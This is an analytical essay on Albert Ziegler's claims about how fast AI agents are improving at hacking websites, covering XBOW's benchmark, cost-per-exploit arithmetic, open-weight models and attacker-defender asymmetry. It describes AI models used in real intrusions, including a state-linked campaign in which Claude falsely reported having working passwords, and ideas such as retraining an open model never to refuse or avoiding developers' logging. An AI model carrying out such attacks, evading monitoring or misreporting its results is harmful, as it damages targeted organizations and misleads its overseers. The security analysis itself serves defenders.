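# Albert Ziegler on AI hacking and the balance between attackers and defenders

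## Who Albert Ziegler is and how he measures AI hacking

Albert Ziegler is a mathematician turned machine learning engineer and the head of AI at XBOW, a company whose AI agents break into customers' websites, with permission, to find security flaws before criminals do. In blog posts and interviews, mostly from 2026, he argues that AI models are getting better at hacking very quickly, and that the cheap ones are already good enough for attackers. He advises defenders to use the same models to attack their own systems first. Much of his argument depends on XBOW's own test results.

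Albert Ziegler has a PhD in mathematics and was one of the three people who conceived and built GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, according to Bookswagon's *Albert Ziegler*, an author biography from his time at GitHub. A later biography, AbeBooks' *Albert Ziegler*, lists him as Copilot's founding engineer and the designer of its prompt engineering system, which selects the text given to the model. At XBOW he does similar work on a larger scale, developing the systems around models that other companies build.

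XBOW sells automated attacks as a service, so it gains if readers accept Ziegler's conclusions. If AI attackers are cheap and numerous, companies need more testing than human testers can supply. If a model on its own is not enough, they need a product like XBOW's. Ziegler is open about this interest, and several of his posts end by inviting the reader to book a demo or start a test. XBOW also depends on model developers for early access. It had early access to Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and xAI's Grok 4.7, and Ziegler reviewed all of them. Six weeks after the GPT-5.5 review, his colleague Ford (2026) announced in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that the model was now part of what XBOW sells.

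Outsiders have complained about XBOW's publicity before. The company made headlines by reaching the top of a leaderboard on HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people who report security flaws. The LessWrong post *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* points out that the ranking was based on "reputation", not money earned. In Ziegler's favor, XBOW mixes models from many developers and has no obvious stake in which one performs best. He also publishes unflattering results, including some about models he had early access to.

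### The terms

An online shop might let each customer view an order at an address ending in the order's number. If the site doesn't check who is making the request, anyone can change the number and read a stranger's order. The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its setup that an attacker could use. A script that goes through the numbers and collects the orders is an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to cause a real effect. A penetration test, or pentest, is an authorized attack on a system to find such flaws. In a black-box test, the tester sees only the running shop, as most attackers would. In a white-box test, the tester can also read the source code. Ziegler (2026) notes in *GPT-5.5* that customers often provide the code because it makes the test more complete.

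An AI model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software repeatedly lets it act through tools, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. This software, called the harness, also sets the agent's instructions and limits and checks its work. Ziegler writes in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (2026) that "a model is a brain without a body", and the harness that XBOW builds serves as the body.

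It also matters who controls the model. Most of the strongest models, called frontier models, run on their developers' computers, so the developers can refuse customers. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it at first gave access only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and run them on their own computers, and the developer can't take them back.

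### The benchmark

XBOW's first benchmark, from 2024, consists of 104 practice targets, each hiding a "flag", a secret that the tester can reach only by breaking in. The company's founder, de Moor (2024), writes in *XBOW now matches the capabilities of a top human pentester* that XBOW paid pentesting firms to create them. A year later, the benchmark was mostly no longer useful. Ziegler wrote in XBOW's July 2025 post *Agents Built From Alloys* that the company's agent had become too good at it, and that XBOW had collected harder cases from open-source projects.

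The current benchmark grew out of those. XBOW takes an open-source application in which it once found a real vulnerability and freezes it at the vulnerable version. It then runs the application and has an agent attack it. The model picks an action, which might be a terminal command, a short program or one of XBOW's own attack tools. The harness vets the action, runs it and returns the result, and the model picks the next one. In the Mythos Preview test, the agent could take up to 80 actions. To pass, the agent must produce a validated exploit, not just guess correctly where the vulnerability is.

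Ziegler explained in 2025 that agents sometimes succeed after more than 80 steps, but by then they have built up misunderstandings and false assumptions, so starting a fresh agent is more worthwhile. The 80-step limit therefore comes from how XBOW runs its product. A patient attacker has no reason to stop there, and can also start again with a fresh agent, as XBOW does.

The best thing about this design is that it requires a working exploit. Language models tend to report something even when they haven't found a real vulnerability. Ziegler (2026), in *AI for Pentesting*, compares them to a dog that can't find the ball and proudly brings back a stick. A benchmark that accepted plausible reports would reward these false findings.

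Every score, though, measures a model and its harness together. In an experiment described in the 2025 post, XBOW gave each challenge to two agents and counted it as solved if either succeeded. Two agents running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.0 solved 57.5% of the challenges, two running Google's Gemini 2.5 solved 46.4%, and one of each solved 57.2%. Ziegler's team then built an agent that switched at random between the two models within a single conversation, with each model treating the other's earlier messages as its own. Two of these agents solved 68.8%, even though only the harness had changed.

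The effect can also lower a model's score. According to XBOW's summary of Ziegler's September 2026 review of Grok 4.7, the model's results were mixed until he separated them by harness, which showed a substantial improvement over Grok 4.6 in Build, xAI's own harness. A poor score in XBOW's harness may only mean that the model and the harness fit badly.

### Miss rate and odds

Ziegler's main metric is the miss rate, the share of the benchmark's known vulnerabilities that a model fails to find. If it finds 90 out of 100, the miss rate is 10%. The more familiar pass rate, or hit rate, is the share the model does find, which is 90% in this example.

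In the Mythos Preview review he added a second measure, the odds of discovery:

odds = hit rate ÷ miss rate

A model that finds 80% of the flaws has odds of 80 to 20, or 4. At 90%, the odds are 90 to 10, or 9. Going from 80% to 90% removes half of the misses and more than doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of the misses and raises the odds from 1 to 1.5. An ordinary chart shows both steps as the same height. Odds show the differences between models near the top of a test more clearly than pass rates, which bunch together near 100%.

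This is the right way for a defender to look at it, since each flaw the test misses stays open. It is less suitable for an attacker, who needs only one way in, can try many targets, and so will hardly notice the difference between a tool that works 80% of the time and one that works 90%.

Odds also magnify noise. If a model solves 90 of a benchmark's 100 cases, sampling error allows a true rate from about 84% to 96%, or odds from about 5 to 24. At 98 solved cases, one more lucky run moves the odds from 49 to 99. Ziegler doesn't state in the text of his spring 2026 reviews how many cases the set contains. Agents also vary between runs, enough that XBOW wants at least four to look at a part of a customer's site before counting it as covered. It helps that every model faces the same applications, so an unusually hard case lowers all their scores. Still, a small difference in odds between two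 strong models deserves little weight, while a miss rate that falls by half or more is harder to attribute to luck.

### How Opus 4.7 went from weak to strong

A miss rate is only meaningful alongside a budget, because almost any model finds more if it can keep going. The budget can be set in actions, running time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The choice of unit determined whether Opus 4.7 was a step backwards or forwards.

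Ziegler describes XBOW's test of Opus 4.7 in *Smaller Bites, Bigger Meals* (2026), which he published on 16 April, the day Anthropic released the model. XBOW gave each model a fixed number of completions, which are single responses that each choose an action. Opus 4.7 found noticeably fewer vulnerabilities than earlier models. Ziegler remarks that new versions are rarely worse, though they do not always improve, so his team looked at what the agents were doing. They saw that Opus 4.7 took small, targeted steps, while Opus 4.6 wrote long, ambitious scripts that tried several ideas at once.

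Suppose one model writes 3,000 tokens per action and another writes 1,000. With a cap of 80 actions, the first can write 240,000 tokens and the second 80,000. If the cap is instead 240,000 tokens each, the first still gets 80 actions, but the second gets 240. Neither model has changed, but the second now has three times as many chances to look at a result and correct its course.

In XBOW's tests, Opus 4.7 needed more completions to reach a vulnerability but fewer total tokens. It also did better when XBOW measured how long the chosen actions took to run. That measure excludes the model's own response time, which XBOW couldn't compare fairly because it had a pre-production version.

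XBOW changed its metric after a disappointing result for Opus 4.7, a model to which it had exclusive early access, and that order of events is a little awkward. It might not have checked the script lengths if Opus 4.7 had come out on top the first time. But its explanation for the flip holds up well, because it rests on a visible difference in how the two models write, and two separate measures agree with it. Ziegler also reports that even at its maximum effort setting, Opus 4.7 still took far smaller steps than other models. He had just started a further trial, with no result yet, in which he used the prompt to tell the model that it had few iterations and should prefer ambitious instructions.

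On a short task, Opus 4.7 was clearly better than Opus 4.6 without any change to how performance was measured. XBOW showed each model 200 cases from real login pages and asked it to click the right small button. Opus 4.6 clicked it perfectly 54.5% of the time, and Opus 4.7 did so 98.5% of the time.

The affair affected later comparisons. When Ziegler charted Mythos Preview's pass rate against the number of actions in May, he left out Opus 4.7, saying this statistic was less relevant for it. He measured Mythos Preview's gain against Opus 4.6 instead. That is defensible, but the headline gain is therefore over a model that Anthropic had already replaced by the time the review appeared.

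Counting tokens can also skew a comparison, because developers charge different prices for them. In XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle*, from July 2026, Ziegler found Grok 4.5 close to GPT-5.5 when he counted tokens and clearly ahead of it over a wide range of budgets when he counted dollars. Kassianik and two co-authors (2026), who have no connection to XBOW, reached a similar view of how to test in *Beyond Success Rate*. They tried models on both hacking challenges and defensive investigations, compared them at fixed levels of cost, and argue that benchmarks for security agents should measure economic efficiency alongside success. A ranking is close to meaningless unless it specifies a budget, though no single budget is correct.

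### What the benchmark leaves out

Outsiders can't rerun the current test, so readers have to trust XBOW's choice of cases and its scoring. XBOW made an earlier benchmark set public, but the frozen applications and the harness behind the 2026 scores are internal.

XBOW picked flaws that it had already found, so a 10% miss rate on them doesn't show that a model would find 90% of all the flaws in a real application, some of which nobody has ever found. A set built from XBOW's past successes also probably leans towards the kinds of bugs that AI agents are good at finding. Since the projects are open source, a newer model may have read about a flaw or its fix during training, which Ziegler doesn't address in these reviews.

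The cases also cover only part of real hacking. They are all web applications, so the scores give little evidence of how well a model can attack browsers, operating systems or the software inside devices, which XBOW's experts examined separately in the Mythos Preview review. Because of how XBOW collected the cases, every flaw can be found from the code alone, but Ziegler stresses that many real flaws come from configuration or from safe components combined in an unsafe way. And in the task as he described it in 2025, the agent knew which part of the site to attack and what kind of bug to look for. If that is still so, the benchmark skips much of the searching that a real intruder has to do.

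A frozen application also has no security team to watch the logs, block suspicious visitors or shut the system down, and the test ends at the first working exploit, which is only the start of a serious attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the later stages with simulated networks in which the model has to chain attacks from one machine to the next. In *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks* (2026), an otherwise bullish post, Ziegler grants that XBOW works within the agreed limits of a pentest, and that a full attack would also involve moving through the network, staying hidden in it and stealing data.

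## How fast he says AI hacking is advancing

Ziegler's evidence on the pace starts in August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5. In OpenAI's own tests, the model did about as well as its predecessor, o3, on hacking challenges and couldn't get through any of the simulated networks unaided. XBOW got much better results, described in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025). When XBOW replaced the earlier mix of Sonnet and Gemini in its harness with GPT-5, the pass rate on its internal benchmark rose from 55% to 79%, and the median successful attack took 17 steps instead of 24. On live targets from HackerOne, the new agent broke into nearly twice as many sites in the same time, which fits the title's "doubling" better than the benchmark gain does.

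De Moor and Ziegler concluded that progress in offensive AI was "accelerating dramatically". In their chart of XBOW's success rates over time, the largest jump so far came with GPT-5. One large jump at the end is weak evidence of acceleration, though, because the next model might have brought a small one.

By March 2026 Ziegler was disputing the International AI Safety Report 2026's conclusion that fully autonomous attacks weren't possible yet. He said the conclusion was about general-purpose AI, and that XBOW's purpose-built agents attacked real production systems every day without human involvement. One of the agents' attacks chained 48 steps together.

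### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5

Ziegler's clearest numbers are in his 23 April 2026 review of GPT-5.5, which gives miss rates for three models that were each strong when released. The odds below follow from those rates.

| Model | Released | Miss rate | Odds of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 18% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 10% | 9 |

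The odds tripled in about six months and then doubled in under three, a sixfold rise in all. That is very fast, and it even seems to be accelerating slightly, but three models are too few to tell an accelerating trend from a steady one with uneven release dates. Ziegler doesn't say whether all three ran in the same version of XBOW's harness. If XBOW improved the harness between models, some of the gain came from the harness rather than the models.

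These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones. GPT-5 missed 21% of the benchmark in August 2025, when it passed 79%, but missed 40% in the April 2026 review. XBOW must have changed the cases or the conditions in between, so comparing the 79% with GPT-5.5's 90% badly understates the improvement.

In the April review, GPT-5.5 found more vulnerabilities without the source code than GPT-5 did with it. Without the code, a tester has to infer from the site's responses where a check is missing, and eight months of progress more than made up for that handicap. When XBOW gave GPT-5.5 the code as well, the model did so well that Ziegler declared the white-box benchmark dead, though he gives no white-box percentage in the text. Once a model solves nearly everything on a benchmark, the benchmark can't show how much better the next model is.

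Ziegler also says that GPT-5.4 found flaws in fewer actions than GPT-5, and that GPT-5.5 then found flaws its predecessors never reached. In XBOW's set of situations where an agent ought to abandon an approach, GPT-5.5 carried on too long half as often as earlier GPT models or Opus. When a search has a limited budget, giving up on dead ends sooner leaves more actions for promising leads.

### Mythos Preview

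Ziegler published his results for Mythos Preview on 12 May, about two months after XBOW began testing the model. He reports that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both models had the source code.

If the 42% applies to the 18% miss rate he had published for Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview missed about 10.4%. That would put it level with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was releasing to everyone. The two reviews may not have used identical conditions, but AISI's tests also found the two models close. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. The same tests support Ziegler's remark that the step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 was several times the usual one between minor versions. GPT-5.4 passed 52.4% of the tasks, so the odds of success rose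 from 1.1 to 2.5.

Mythos Preview stood out more clearly for needing far fewer tokens than other models to find a flaw and for being unusually good at reading code. XBOW tested how much it relied on the code and the live site by taking away one or the other. Its performance dropped more without the live site, even though every flaw in the set is visible in the code. Other models' performance dropped even more without the live site, which fits Ziegler's view that reading code is Mythos Preview's greatest strength.

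XBOW's experts also tried Mythos Preview on software outside the benchmark. In Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, it found more real bugs with fewer false alarms than earlier models. In work on the sandbox of V8, Chromium's JavaScript engine, it found real bugs where earlier approaches had produced many reports but no real bugs. It also made sense of firmware for unusual devices. Its judgment about what was safe or important was less impressive. These results show that the progress extends beyond websites, but Ziegler gives no counts for the browser and firmware work, so the size of the progress there is unclear.

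### The same months on simulated networks

AISI has no product to sell, so its network tests are a good check on Ziegler's account. In spring 2026 its main test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Digital Watch reported that GPT-5.5 was the second, succeeding in 2 of 10 attempts, and that no model had yet finished Cooling Tower, a test on a simulated industrial control system.

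AISI had two estimates of how quickly models' hacking ability was doubling. In May, it reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had each substantially exceeded both estimates, but that it was unclear whether this was a new, faster trend. AISI's conclusion is more careful than Ziegler's talk of acceleration, and its evidence covers more kinds of hacking.

Results over the following months supported Ziegler. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on another hacking benchmark, ExploitBench (The Hacker News, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests*, 2026). In December, GPT-6 Astra and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat Zero Energy, the hardest network AISI had built (Kovacs, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, 2026). Zero Energy imitates a company that has secured its systems properly. AISI had not built a route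 through it, so the models had to find their own (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. AISI ran the test with the models' safeguards off and without defenders, who might have noticed the intruders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Despite these limits, in eight months models went from first beating a small, weakly defended network to reliably beating a hardened one. XBOW's benchmark could hardly show a change of that size, because GPT-5.5 had already solved nine-tenths of its cases.

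Progress from one version to the next can be hard to judge. Ziegler found a gain for Grok 4.7 in xAI's own harness, but it doesn't appear on an independent leaderboard of black-box attacks on websites. In the November results of BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, Grok 4.7 solved 18 of 100 cases and Grok 4.6 solved 21, a gap small enough to be chance. Someone who had tested only there would have concluded that xAI's model had stopped improving.

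BB Arena's scores also show how much a 10% miss rate depends on the test. The top-scoring model, Claude Opus 5, solved only 22 of the 100 cases. The agent gets no hints, and a case counts as solved only if the agent proves four stages of the attack, from the first break to the complete chain.

### The threshold for open-weight models

Ziegler's more distinctive claim is about the models that trail the best ones. In an August 2026 interview for CyberScoop's *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, he said that open-weight and other second-rank models were "crossing a certain threshold" more than catching up. Half a year earlier, he said, an open-weight model on a long and complex task "would just get lost", but such a model could now keep going until it succeeded.

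This might happen suddenly because modest gains in reliability at each step compound over a long attack. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps, and one serious mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 8% of its attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 60%. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the change will be less abrupt than this, but the principle holds. It also explains why extra time used to be of little help, because an agent that has lost track of what it is doing won't make progress with another hundred actions.

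A model can cross this threshold without narrowing the gap to the leading models. If open-weight models stay six months behind, they still reach any given level of ability six months after the leaders did. For someone defending an ordinary website, whether a model has crossed the threshold matters more than how it ranks against other models.

Ziegler gave CyberScoop no success rates for the older open-weight models, so the "half a year" is his impression of XBOW's tests. But outside evidence supports his claim that open-weight models are now good enough. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had similar hacking ability. By Ziegler's measure, Opus 4.6 found 82% of the flaws in XBOW's benchmark.

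### The forecast

Earlier that summer, Ziegler wrote in XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* that GLM-5.2 was not the next Mythos, but would have been if it had come out half a year earlier. He added that "we can expect Mythos-level capability from open-weight providers in a similar timeframe."

He doesn't say when the half-year begins. The more natural reading of "we can expect" is half a year from the post. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and XBOW lists the post as older than its July reviews of Grok 4.5, so the post seems to date from June or early July. Half a year later is between December 2026 and early January 2027. If he instead means that open-weight models trail by six months, the half-year begins when the model they are trying to match appears. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so its open-weight equal would be due in October.

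"Mythos level" is also imprecise. Ziegler says the post is mostly about black-box testing, and he grants that Mythos is especially good at white-box work. An open-weight model could therefore match Mythos Preview at testing websites from the outside well before matching it at reading code.

Other groups' estimates of the gap are close to his. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 was at the short end of that range. The Decoder reports that it matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on a set of 70 hacking tasks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months. If the lag is counted from Mythos Preview's announcement, an open-weight model would match it between August and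 November by AISI's estimate, and in October or November by Epoch AI's.

Open-weight models will probably match Mythos Preview later than that, because these lags describe how long they take to match a typical leading model. Mythos Preview was well above AISI's trend, so matching it should take unusually long.

Direct tests have not settled the matter. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described it as close to the American models, but not equal to them. In late October Epoch AI reported that, for six Firefox releases, GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes into working exploits before the fixes reached users. This is a serious ability, but the task is easier than what Mythos Preview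 did in Chromium, because a published fix shows the attacker where the flaw is.

Mythos still had a clear lead in network attacks in the summer. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models, nine American and nine Chinese, for *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), and in the original results only Mythos completed a full attack alone. It scored 80 points, against 49 for Grok 4.5 in second place, according to CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026). Booz Allen still expected most of the other 17 to reach Mythos's level within six months, which would be around February 2027. It also found that a Claude Sonnet model that had scored 13 points performed about as well as Mythos when given a cheap harness, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*. An attacker with a good harness may therefore not have to wait for an open-weight model at Mythos's level.

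The most recent comparison is BB Arena's, from 25 November. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved 12 of the 100 cases, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21, one fewer than Claude Opus 5. On black-box web attacks, Chinese developers have about caught up with some strong closed models. But BB Arena's results include no score for Mythos Preview, and a closed model that refuses to attack will score below its real ability. If Ziegler meant October, he was roughly right about the size of the gap, but none of these tests shows an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview by then. If he was counting from his post, the forecast period has a few weeks left.

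## Why he says cheap models help attackers

Ziegler thinks attackers can already manage without an open-weight model that matches Mythos Preview, so his main argument doesn't depend on when one arrives. A defender wants to find every serious flaw in a system, while an attacker needs a single working exploit and usually has many systems to choose from. A model that often fails is therefore much more useful for attack than for defense. If the model is also cheap, the attacker can make up for its failures by running it longer or on more targets.

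In XBOW's post on affordable models, Ziegler concludes that attackers "do not need the most advanced model in the world", only one that finds a working exploit "before the economics stop making sense". He compares Mythos to a Ferrari and cheaper models to a Toyota, which also gets you to work. Mythos is worth its price when time is short and there is enough money. If only the best models could hack, he adds, the problem would be serious but fairly contained, because access rules and high prices would matter a lot. The problem becomes much broader when good-enough models are cheap enough to run everywhere.

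In August he told CyberScoop, "Purely from an attacker's perspective, I think we already are [there]." The article doesn't include the question he was answering, but "there" presumably means the point where a cheap model becomes the better buy. Just before the quote, the reporter explains that law-abiding organizations still have to manage cheap models to use them responsibly, while malicious hackers tend not to care about the collateral damage their agents cause. For example, a thief might not mind if an agent deletes an online shop's orders, a risk the shop can't take when testing its own site. Even a thief has some reason to be careful, though, since a crashed website alerts its owner.

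### What a dollar buys

Anthropic had said that Mythos Preview would cost five times as much as an Opus model, so in his May review of the model, Ziegler asked whether an agent could find more for less money by running a different model for longer. It could on XBOW's benchmark, and he writes that using GPT-5.5 for as long as necessary is often a better choice than using Mythos Preview briefly. But GPT-5.5 was one of the strongest models at the time, so this result shows only that the most expensive model isn't always the best buy.

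The July figures in XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* are more useful. At around $1 per case, Grok 4.5 solved about 75% of the benchmark, while the next-best models solved about 65%. At a few dollars per case it approached 90%, and it solved more than any other model Ziegler tested at budgets from about $1 to $10. GLM-5.2 did better at very small budgets, and GPT-5.5 solved slightly more at much higher ones.

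Grok 4.5's advantage over GPT-5.5 came mostly from xAI's prices, which xAI can change. Similarly, Ziegler left Muse Spark 1.1 out of an earlier cost chart because Meta's preview service rarely reused text the model had already processed, which made the model look more expensive than he expects it to be. His earlier reviews covered cost at the end, but by fall it was in the headline of a post with Steve Buckley, which XBOW's blog lists as *Top AI Models for Offensive Security, Fall 2026: Why Cost Changes Everything*.

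Independent tests give clearer evidence that AI hacking is cheap than that cheaper models lower its cost. Kassianik and two co-authors gave agents 39 hacking challenges, with a limit of $2.10 per attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% at $1.16 per solve. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much cheaper open-weight model, solved 86.4% at $1.45 per solve. It made about 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with about 21 for GPT-5.5, so its lower price per token didn't make each solve cheaper.

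The researchers then calculated that with a limit of 80 cents, DeepSeek's success rate would have fallen to 76.1% and its cost per solve to $1.03. The extra solves under the higher limit had cost about $4.60 each. A defender who needs complete coverage has to pay for those, while an attacker with other targets can give up early and move on. In BB Arena's results, too, the best model and the best value were different. Hy4 Flash had the lowest cost per solve, at $1.24, but it solved only 9 of the 100 cases, while the leader solved 22.

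Prices are also falling fast. *The falling cost of a hack*, by Xint, which sells automated pentests as XBOW does, describes testing seven generally available models on one critical flaw in V8. Eight months earlier, the best model had run for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding it. In July a model found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4. This is a single flaw chosen by a vendor, but the drop is so large that a hack that takes an expensive model today may take a cheap one within months.

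### A thousand dollars and many targets

For an attacker with many similar targets, the number to minimize is

cost per success = cost per run ÷ success rate

Suppose an attacker has $1,000 and can choose between a model that costs $1 per run and succeeds 65% of the time and one that costs $10 per run and succeeds 95% of the time. The money buys 1,000 runs of the cheap model, with about 650 successes at $1.54 each, or 100 runs of the expensive one, with about 95 successes at $10.53 each. To match the cheap model's cost per success, the better model would have to cost $1.46 per run. No model can succeed more than 100% of the time, so once a cheap model works on most targets, an attacker has little reason to pay much more for a better one.

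The example assumes that every target has the right kind of flaw, as every application in XBOW's benchmark does. If only one in 20 real websites had such a flaw, the cost per success would rise to about $31 for the cheap model and $211 for the expensive one. The cheap model would keep its advantage, and both prices would still be low for a criminal.

Differences in the targets' difficulty and value matter more. The cheap model might solve the same easy 65% every time and never the rest, so repeated runs would add nothing. An attacker going after small online shops can ignore the hard cases, but one who wants to get into a particular bank can't, and will gladly pay $10 for a model that works.

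The $1,000 also pays only for the model. If a criminal needs an hour to turn each success into money, 650 successes take 650 hours of work. Cheaper tokens then hardly help, unless agents can do that work too.

### Ten flaws in one system

The difference between attack and defense is clearest when a system has several flaws. Suppose, again as an illustration, that it has ten, and that a model has the same chance of finding each one, independently of the others.

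| Chance of finding each flaw | Attacker finds at least one | Defender finds all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | almost 0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% |
| 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

With a model that finds 90% of flaws, an attacker is almost sure to find a way in, but a defender still leaves at least one flaw open about two times in three. A poor model that finds only 20% is useless for finding every flaw but good enough for an attacker.

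The asymmetry depends heavily on whether the model's chance of finding each flaw is independent of the others. If the ten flaws are the same mistake on ten pages, a model that recognizes the mistake will probably find all of them, and one that doesn't will find none. In the extreme case, the attacker and the defender both succeed 90% of the time, and the asymmetry disappears. Real systems fall between that case and full independence.

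Where independence does hold, it also helps a defender who tests repeatedly. If every run has a fresh 90% chance of finding each flaw, and the defender fixes everything the model finds, the chance that any flaw remains falls from 65% after one run to 10% after two and 1% after three. If instead the model misses the same flaw every time, an attacker with the same model will probably miss it too. The 35% in the table therefore applies to a defender who tests only once.

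### What defenders can do that attackers can't

Defenders can also start earlier. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier points out that a software company can run a flaw-finding AI on its own code and fix what it finds before release. Each fix permanently removes a flaw for every user of the new version, while attackers have to keep finding new ones. Schneier expects the transition to be risky, because attackers will have the same tools and a lot of old code to use them on.

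XBOW's white-box results suggest that access to the code is an advantage, though a smaller one for open-source software, which attackers can also read.

The supply of old flaws may also be finite. If developers remove flaws faster than they add new ones, cheap searching will eventually leave attackers with less to find. Stanislav Fort's company Aisle is trying to speed up that removal. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that Aisle combines proprietary models with open-source models it has trained further, and looks for bugs in hardened code at a fraction of the cost of brute-force searches with frontier models. Cheap models therefore help defenders too, but a fix only protects people who install it, and developers keep writing new code.

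Extra spending may help less with investigating attacks, which is one part of defense. Kassianik and co-authors had models answer 31 questions about recorded intrusions by searching logs. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 per question raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% with less than a seventh as many tool calls. That would favor attackers, who can more easily replace quality with quantity. But the evidence is weak because the recorded attacks are old and public, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each earned about half the points without seeing the logs.

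### From a flaw to a break-in

A working exploit also covers only the early part of an intrusion. Booz Allen divides an intrusion into seven stages, which include scouting the target, getting in, stealing passwords, moving between machines and taking control of the network. During these stages the asymmetry can reverse in the defenders' favor, because they need to notice the intruder only once. If they had an independent 10% chance of noticing at each stage, the intruder would get through all seven undetected only 48% of the time.

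Well-defended targets also give attackers a reason to buy the best model. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat Zero Energy, the hardened network in Kovacs's report, and a low price doesn't help an attacker if the model always fails. The XBOW team that attacked Chrome had to combine three bugs to run code on a Windows machine, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026). Although the model was public, the attack was hardly the cheap kind of hacking Ziegler means when he talks about Toyotas.

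The best models may also be within a criminal's price range. AISI put GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for beating Zero Energy at $168. CyberScoop describes an Anthropic experiment in which coordinated agents found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, and says few organizations could afford such research. Even at $100 per million tokens, the tokens would cost $2,700. For an attacker with a valuable target, the main obstacle is getting access to a top model and using it unnoticed.

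### What real attackers use

The security researcher Joshua Saxe agrees with Ziegler that the cheaper model is the bigger problem, but for a different reason. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that developers of closed models log what their customers do, so an attacker who uses one risks exposing their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 runs privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips, and Saxe thinks it would be trivial to train it never to refuse. He expects a black market in access to such models and wants defenders to get the best models quickly.

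Privacy and low prices don't always come together. Grok 4.5, which gave the best value from $1 to $10 in Ziegler's test, is a closed model that xAI can monitor. An attacker who wants GLM-5.2's privacy has to buy or rent the hardware, or trust a criminal who has done so. Estimates based on ordinary commercial prices therefore understate the cost of a hidden attack, at least until Saxe's black market exists.

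The best-known real case partly fits both arguments. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsors, had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, mostly with ordinary open-source hacking tools, and people made a few important decisions. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported having working passwords when it didn't. The group could tolerate these failures because it had many targets, as Ziegler's argument predicts. But it had chosen a leading commercial model, not a cheap one, and Anthropic could discover the campaign because the group was using its service.

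Ordinary criminals may need even less than Ziegler says. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, saw no increase by September in attacks using flaws unknown to the software's makers, and guessed that years-old flaws still bring in enough money. Many attacks use no software flaw. Axios cites Verizon data in which only about a quarter of attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees exploited a vulnerability. Finding exploits cheaply directly affects that quarter, but AI also helps with phishing and other ways in. Attackers are still adopting agents. In October Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, described hackers turning into "AI agent babysitters" while models attacked websites on their own.

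Ziegler's claim is about what attackers can do now. In his posts on Mythos Preview, affordable models and Grok 4.5, and in the CyberScoop interview, he doesn't say who will gain in the long run. De Moor, XBOW's founder, has predicted that defenders will eventually win, but Ziegler's argument doesn't depend on that. Cheap models could favor attackers for years while old flaws remain unfixed, and still leave software safer in the end.

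## Using offensive AI for defense, and the risk of misuse

An old flaw helps attackers only until someone fixes it. Ziegler advises defenders to keep attacking their own systems with AI so that they find such flaws first. In his March 2026 post on XBOW's autonomous attacks, he points out that the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities grew by more than 48,000 entries in 2025, about 130 a day. He adds that attackers exploited roughly 30% of vulnerabilities on or before the day they became public, presumably counting only those that attackers exploited at all. He concludes that a company that orders a pentest once a year, or even once a quarter, is exposed for most of the year.

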